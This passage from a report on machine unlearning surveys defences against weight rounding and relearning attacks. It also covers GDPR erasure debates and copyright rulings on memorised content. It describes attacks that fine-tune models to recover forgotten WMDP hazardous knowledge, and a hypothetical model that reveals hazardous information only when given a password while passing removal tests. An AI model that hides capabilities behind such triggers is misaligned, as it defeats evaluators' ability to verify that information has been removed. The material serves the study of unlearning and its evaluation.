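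Other methods from 2026 also hold up better when weights are rounded. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, change only the layers that affect the forget set strongly and the retain set weakly. They report less recovery at both 8 and 4 bits but don't claim to guarantee erasure. With *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the 4-bit model scored 5.8 for reproducing forgotten news articles, compared with 20.1 for a retrained model. The method resists rounding but suppresses too much, as many of the adapters and filters did.

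### Newer defences against relearning

Resistance to further training has also improved, though the older methods look no better than before. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO on Zephyr-7B and WMDP's biology questions. Unlearning lowered accuracy from about 64% to 26%. Three rounds of training on samples from the forget set raised it to 51%, and in a test that varied the number of samples, 60 were enough to raise it to 63%, almost its original level. With the paper's own defence added, accuracy after 60 samples was 36%.

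*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports lower accuracy after retraining on WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's set of historical years. Its method targets the minor components of a model's internal vectors, the directions in which they vary least. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that resistance depends on which weights move rather than how far they move in total. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), the JensUn++ method kept forgotten knowledge from resurfacing during further training on retained data. This is a milder version of the treatment that defeated RMU in Doshi and Stickland's tests.

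Reisizadeh and colleagues train a model against probes on several layers at once, so it has to make the answer unreadable in those layers as well as in the output. After retraining on a small part of the forget set, their model reproduced 61% less forgotten text than the best-known method built to resist relearning, but it scored only 19% lower on questions about the same articles. Good results against probes are also weaker evidence when the method trained against the same kind of probe.

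Deeb and Roger's test is less reliable for defences designed to resist fine-tuning, because it assumes that fine-tuning will bring out whatever the weights contain. If a model is hard to fine-tune, recovery will be low whether or not the information is gone. In the discussion of his post, Roger imagines a model that reveals hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise resists all retraining. Such a model would pass the test with the information still in its weights. So far, this kind of resistance has tended to fail. When Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to block harmful fine-tuning, and searched a wider range of learning rates, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

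A fairer standard is a model that was never trained on the information. Shilov and colleagues used one when they compared how much biology text different models needed to catch up. A model treated with RMU needed about a seventh as much as a model trained on strictly filtered data. This comparison requires training a second model from scratch, and few of the 2026 methods have been tested with it.

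Changing a model's weights can remove memorised facts, but it doesn't show that they are gone. If supposedly forgotten facts come back after rounding the weights or training the model on other facts, they were still in the weights. Failing to recover them is inconclusive, because the test may have been too weak. A guardrail leaves the weights that learned the material unchanged, so there is no removal to test.

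## What data protection and copyright law ask for

A guardrail changes what a system outputs without removing anything from the model, so whether it satisfies a law depends on whether the law covers the outputs or the information stored in the model. European data protection law may cover both, but regulators disagree over whether weights contain personal data. Courts disagree over whether weights can be copies of copyrighted works. Some copyright claims also concern how a developer obtained and copied the training data, which no unlearning method can change.

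### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful use of the data. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal obligations and some research. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If the right applies to an address in a training file, the developer clearly has to delete it from the file.

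Article 17 doesn't mention trained models. Bogen and colleagues stress that whether it covers them is still up for debate, though machine learning researchers often assume it does. Bogen's group also thinks it would be extreme to read the law as requiring a developer to delete a whole model, trained on data from thousands of people or more, because one person asked. Unlearning appeals to researchers because it falls between deleting the model and doing nothing.

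The right remedy also depends on the reason for the request. If a company trained on someone's data without consent, hiding the data from users may not address the complaint, which is about the training. If the company retrains the model without that data, the person may have no further complaint, even if the new model can still infer something about them from data that other people agreed to share. For someone who wants strangers to stop getting their phone number, retraining may not be enough, because the new model might still produce the number.

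The law on search engines offers a precedent for suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. They think this is the closest legal match for filtering a model's outputs, and expect that regulators would judge a filter by how hard it is to get the information out anyway. The comparison is imperfect because a web page's publisher may have a separate right to keep it online after Google removes the link, whereas a developer whose model has memorised an address put the address there itself and can't rely on a separate publisher's right.

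### Whether weights contain personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models don't store personal data, because they contain fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them, not information about individuals. gdpr.blog.hu's *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024) reprints the authority's conclusions. On its view, people can't demand erasure from the model itself, but they can make claims about the inputs and outputs of a system built on it. Developers still have to follow the law when they train on personal data, but a violation during training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

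The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different position that December. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and so outside the GDPR. The EDPB said no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it and the parameters look nothing like the original text. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

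Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if two things are both so unlikely as to be insignificant:

- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can access than of one that anybody can download. The Board also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. A developer who claims a model is anonymous but can't document it may breach the GDPR's accountability rules for that reason alone.

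The opinion gives developers an incentive to remove data properly. The Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the operation of an unlawfully trained model if the developer has since made it anonymous and can show that running it involves no personal data. The earlier violation would then not affect later use of the model, but it might if personal data remains.

The opinion guides national regulators, but it isn't legislation, and courts can disagree with it. In February 2025 the French regulator, the CNIL, published practical recommendations that bear on the dispute but don't settle it. The CNIL accepts that cost or technical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request, and that a developer may be able to filter outputs instead when retraining would be disproportionate. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained.

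In September the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people, but not necessarily for everyone else who holds it. The case did not concern AI, but a company that rents a model could use it to argue that the weights are personal data only for the developer. No court has taken any of these positions in deciding whether someone can have their data erased from a model's weights.

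### A filter as the answer to an erasure request

On the Hamburg view, the weights contain nothing to erase, so an erasure request can only apply to the system's inputs and outputs. A filter is therefore a sensible response, but it has to work, and the developer must still delete the person's data from its ordinary files.

In the EDPB's view, a filter can help with only one half of the test. It makes personal data harder to obtain through queries, but the Board writes that regulators should also consider direct access to the model, and that measures aimed at outputs may have no effect on direct extraction. Keeping the weights secret reduces the number of people who could attempt extraction, but the developer's staff still could, and the test expressly includes the developer.

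A person in the training data doesn't necessarily have the right to have the weights changed. They need one of the grounds in Article 17, and the developer could reply that the model never memorised anything about them, which is quite possible for someone mentioned once in a trillion tokens. The developer would have to support this by testing the model without its filters, because tests of the filtered system can't show that the model memorised nothing.

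Elsewhere in the opinion, the Board treats filters more favourably. Developers often justify training on personal data by a "legitimate interest", which they have to weigh against the interests of the people concerned, and measures that reduce the harm can tip the balance. According to the IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, these measures include output filters and removing or suppressing personal data after training. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes such removal or suppression as offering rights beyond the GDPR. Since the Board distinguishes such measures from what the law already requires, a developer could argue that Article 17 doesn't by itself require unlearning. This reading is plausible, but the Board didn't explicitly adopt it.

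### GEMA v OpenAI: lyrics in the weights

Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, so it matters whether a model that has memorised a text counts as a copy of it. A German court ruled in November 2025 that it does.

GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine German song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models, as it did in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It separately prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or making them available in the chatbot's outputs. Each breach of either prohibition can be fined up to €250,000. Like the unlearning literature, the court distinguished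 between what a model holds and what it outputs, and it found infringement in both.

OpenAI didn't dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, with web search switched off. It returned recognisable lyrics, in several cases mixed with invented lines. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, because texts this long and complex don't appear by chance. OpenAI objected that users can provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with a prompt of 13 small puzzles whose answers together spelled out lines from two of the songs. The court thought this instead showed how much steering a provoked output takes, and GEMA's questions had not steered the chatbot in that way.

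In German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. OpenAI argued that its models contain no identifiable piece of data that holds a lyric. The lack of such a piece makes unlearning hard, but the judges didn't accept it as a defence, because the models could generate the lyrics in recognisable form. An MP3 file is likewise a copy even though it leaves out much of the original recording, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file.

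The court held, almost in passing, that a copy exists even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, though it cited a legal commentary to the contrary. On this reasoning, a perfect output filter would bring OpenAI into compliance with the second prohibition but leave it in breach of the first. A filter would make memorisation harder to prove, since GEMA relied on the outputs as evidence. But the court also mentioned methods that detect memorised text from the probability the model assigns to each token.

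The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that research has not yet found a way to unlearn particular content. It applied the EU copyright exception for text and data mining to copies made while preparing a training set, but not to copies that remain in the model. It added that the exception doesn't cover training on protected works if developers can't prevent memorisation. OpenAI asked for six months to comply, but the court refused because the company had known about the infringement since GEMA's warning letter a year earlier and could have bought a licence or, by its own account, trained a new model in six months.

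A method that changes the weights could in principle satisfy the first prohibition, and the safest such method would be retraining without the lyrics. It is less clear how a court would treat a model that stops reproducing a lyric but reproduces it again after someone rounds the weights. GEMA could argue that the lyric was still fixed in the model and only harder to perceive. No court appears to have tested that argument.

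The judgment isn't settled law. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) also points to a case on related questions before the Court of Justice, C-250/25. In a judgment of 31 July 2026, the same Munich court prohibited a company from copying several musical works to train a music generator, even when the copying takes place in the United States (LG München I, 2026). Such an order applies to the act of training, so a company could not comply with it by using a filter or an unlearning method.

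### Getty Images v Stability AI and Bartz v Anthropic

A week before the GEMA judgment, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. The picture agency Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion, a model that Stability AI had trained abroad and then brought into the United Kingdom, was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The court rejected this because the model's weights don't store the photographs, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains. Getty did win a limited trademark claim because some generated pictures included its watermark, and the court held Stability AI responsible rather than the users.

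The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright sees a sharp contrast with the Munich ruling. The rulings do differ on the law, but the facts also differed. The Munich model had output the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple questions, while the evidence in London was that the model didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures. An English court might therefore decide that the Getty ruling doesn't apply to a language model that reproduces a book. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, so the ruling could still be overturned.

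Getty had also complained about the model's outputs in the London case, but it dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question with a kind of filter.

Filtering mattered more directly in *Bartz v Anthropic*, in which three authors sued the company behind the chatbot Claude. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that training on their books was fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without a licence. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, as the authors claimed. But the authors didn't allege that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block such text. Alsup wrote that the authors would have had a different case if the outputs users saw had infringed.

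Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that this wasn't fair use, whatever the company later did with them. The parties settled for $1.5 billion before any appeals court had considered the fair-use ruling. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

| | Does the model hold a copy? | What about the outputs? | Status |
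|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Yes, the memorised lyrics are copies | They infringe, and OpenAI is responsible | Appealed |
| Getty v Stability AI | No, the weights don't store the pictures | Getty dropped the copyright claim but won a limited trademark claim | Permission to appeal granted |
| Bartz v Anthropic | Assumed for the sake of argument | The authors alleged no infringing outputs | Settled |

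The same model and filter could therefore be lawful under Alsup's reasoning but unlawful under the Munich court's. A developer who offers the model in both the United States and Germany has to meet the stricter requirement, withdraw the model from Germany, or buy a licence.

Bogen and colleagues' analysis of American copyright law deliberately leaves aside whether the weights are copies, a question on which the courts in Munich and London differ. It focuses on the training data and the outputs, and finds problems with both removal and suppression as remedies. Removal can fail to prevent an infringing output, as with the photographs of Spiderman costumes. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs of the character. Removal can also go too far, because copyright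 permits parody, criticism and some other uses that a model without the material could no longer support.

They also warn against using a retrained model as evidence. A defendant might retrain without the plaintiff's book, show that the new model still writes something similar, and argue that the book wasn't the cause. But the remaining data may contain other copies of the book or works derived from it. A plaintiff who shows that the retrained model writes something different hasn't proved much either, because two models trained on identical data can also give different outputs.

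### What the experts told regulators

In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought academic experts together with data protection regulators from several countries. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises the discussion. The experts agreed that exact and approximate unlearning were both mainly research topics and that developers were not yet using either routinely. Most developers relied on filters instead.

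The summary takes no position on whether personal information exists inside a model. Like Bogen and colleagues, it concludes that neither suppression nor removal can replace the other. This isn't independent support for their paper, because two of the four outside researchers named as attending, Cooper and Liu, co-wrote it. The other two, Shi and Maini, led the work on FlexOlmo and TOFU.

A test of unlearning should match the legal purpose. If the aim is to stop a model from reciting a book, the test should look for recitation, and a good plot summary shouldn't count as a failure. If the aim is to protect someone's privacy, a reworded fact is as bad as a quotation. A private fact may also not appear in any single text. Gray and Smith give the example of a dataset in which one sentence says that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another says that John's house is in Washington.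 Together they imply that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, but neither sentence says so, and a search for sentences that do would find nothing to delete.

The experts also discussed collecting deletion requests and handling them together at the next scheduled retraining. That would spread the cost of retraining over many requests, but developers increasingly update an existing base model instead of training a new one, and they may not want to lose the performance that the deleted material adds. Legal deadlines also make waiting harder. California's privacy law, for example, gives a business 45 days to act on a deletion request, or 90 with an extension. At least one expert argued that what a model stores matters regardless of what it usually outputs, because users can get past filters.

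### One erasure request in three systems

Suppose Maria Keller gave her home address in an email to a company's customer support department. The company later used its support emails to build an assistant, and she now has a valid legal ground for asking the company to erase her address. The company has to delete the email from its archives and training files in any case, but what it can truthfully tell her about the assistant depends on how it built the assistant.

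The company fine-tuned a model on the emails and now relies only on a filter that blocks any reply containing her address. The company can certify that the filter is running and that the address didn't appear in replies to a stated number of test prompts, but not that it has erased the address from the model, because it hasn't changed the model. It should also tell her that the filter keeps her address, or a coded form of it, to recognise it. That record probably needs its own legal justification.

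On the Hamburg view, this could be a complete answer as far as the model is concerned, but on the EDPB's view, the company would also need evidence about the model without its filter. It could get that evidence by trying to extract the address from the unfiltered model. If the attempts failed, the company could report what it had tried, but not that extraction is impossible.

With a deletable module, the company has trained separate adapters on separate groups of emails. To delete an email, it removes the email from its group, trains a new adapter on the rest and destroys the old one, including saved checkpoints. If no other group contained a copy and nothing shared by the adapters was tuned on the email, the company can certify that no part of the system still in use learned from it. This is the strongest of the statements about training, and the retraining records can support it.

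The statement covers only the email, not other sources of the address. If Keller's address was also in an online directory, the developer of the base model may have trained on it, and the company usually has no way to find out. The company also cannot promise that the assistant will never produce the address. Keller would have to send a separate request to the base model's developer, who would be in the same position as the company with only a filter.

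**Lookup store.** If the company kept the emails in a store and never trained on them, it can delete the email along with its summaries and search vectors. It can then certify that the assistant can no longer look the email up and that the company never trained the model on it. For Keller this is about as good as the deletable module and much quicker, but the same doubt about the base model remains.

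The company can certify less if it trained the model on the emails with lookups in place of the facts, as in a Limited Memory Language Model. It can still state that it has deleted the entry, but the claim that the weights never learned the address is based on how such models behave on average. Raeesi and Roed's audit found few deleted answers in the weights, but that doesn't show whether Keller's address is one of them. The company would have to test for her address specifically and search the store for other entries that reveal it, such as a delivery note to the same house.
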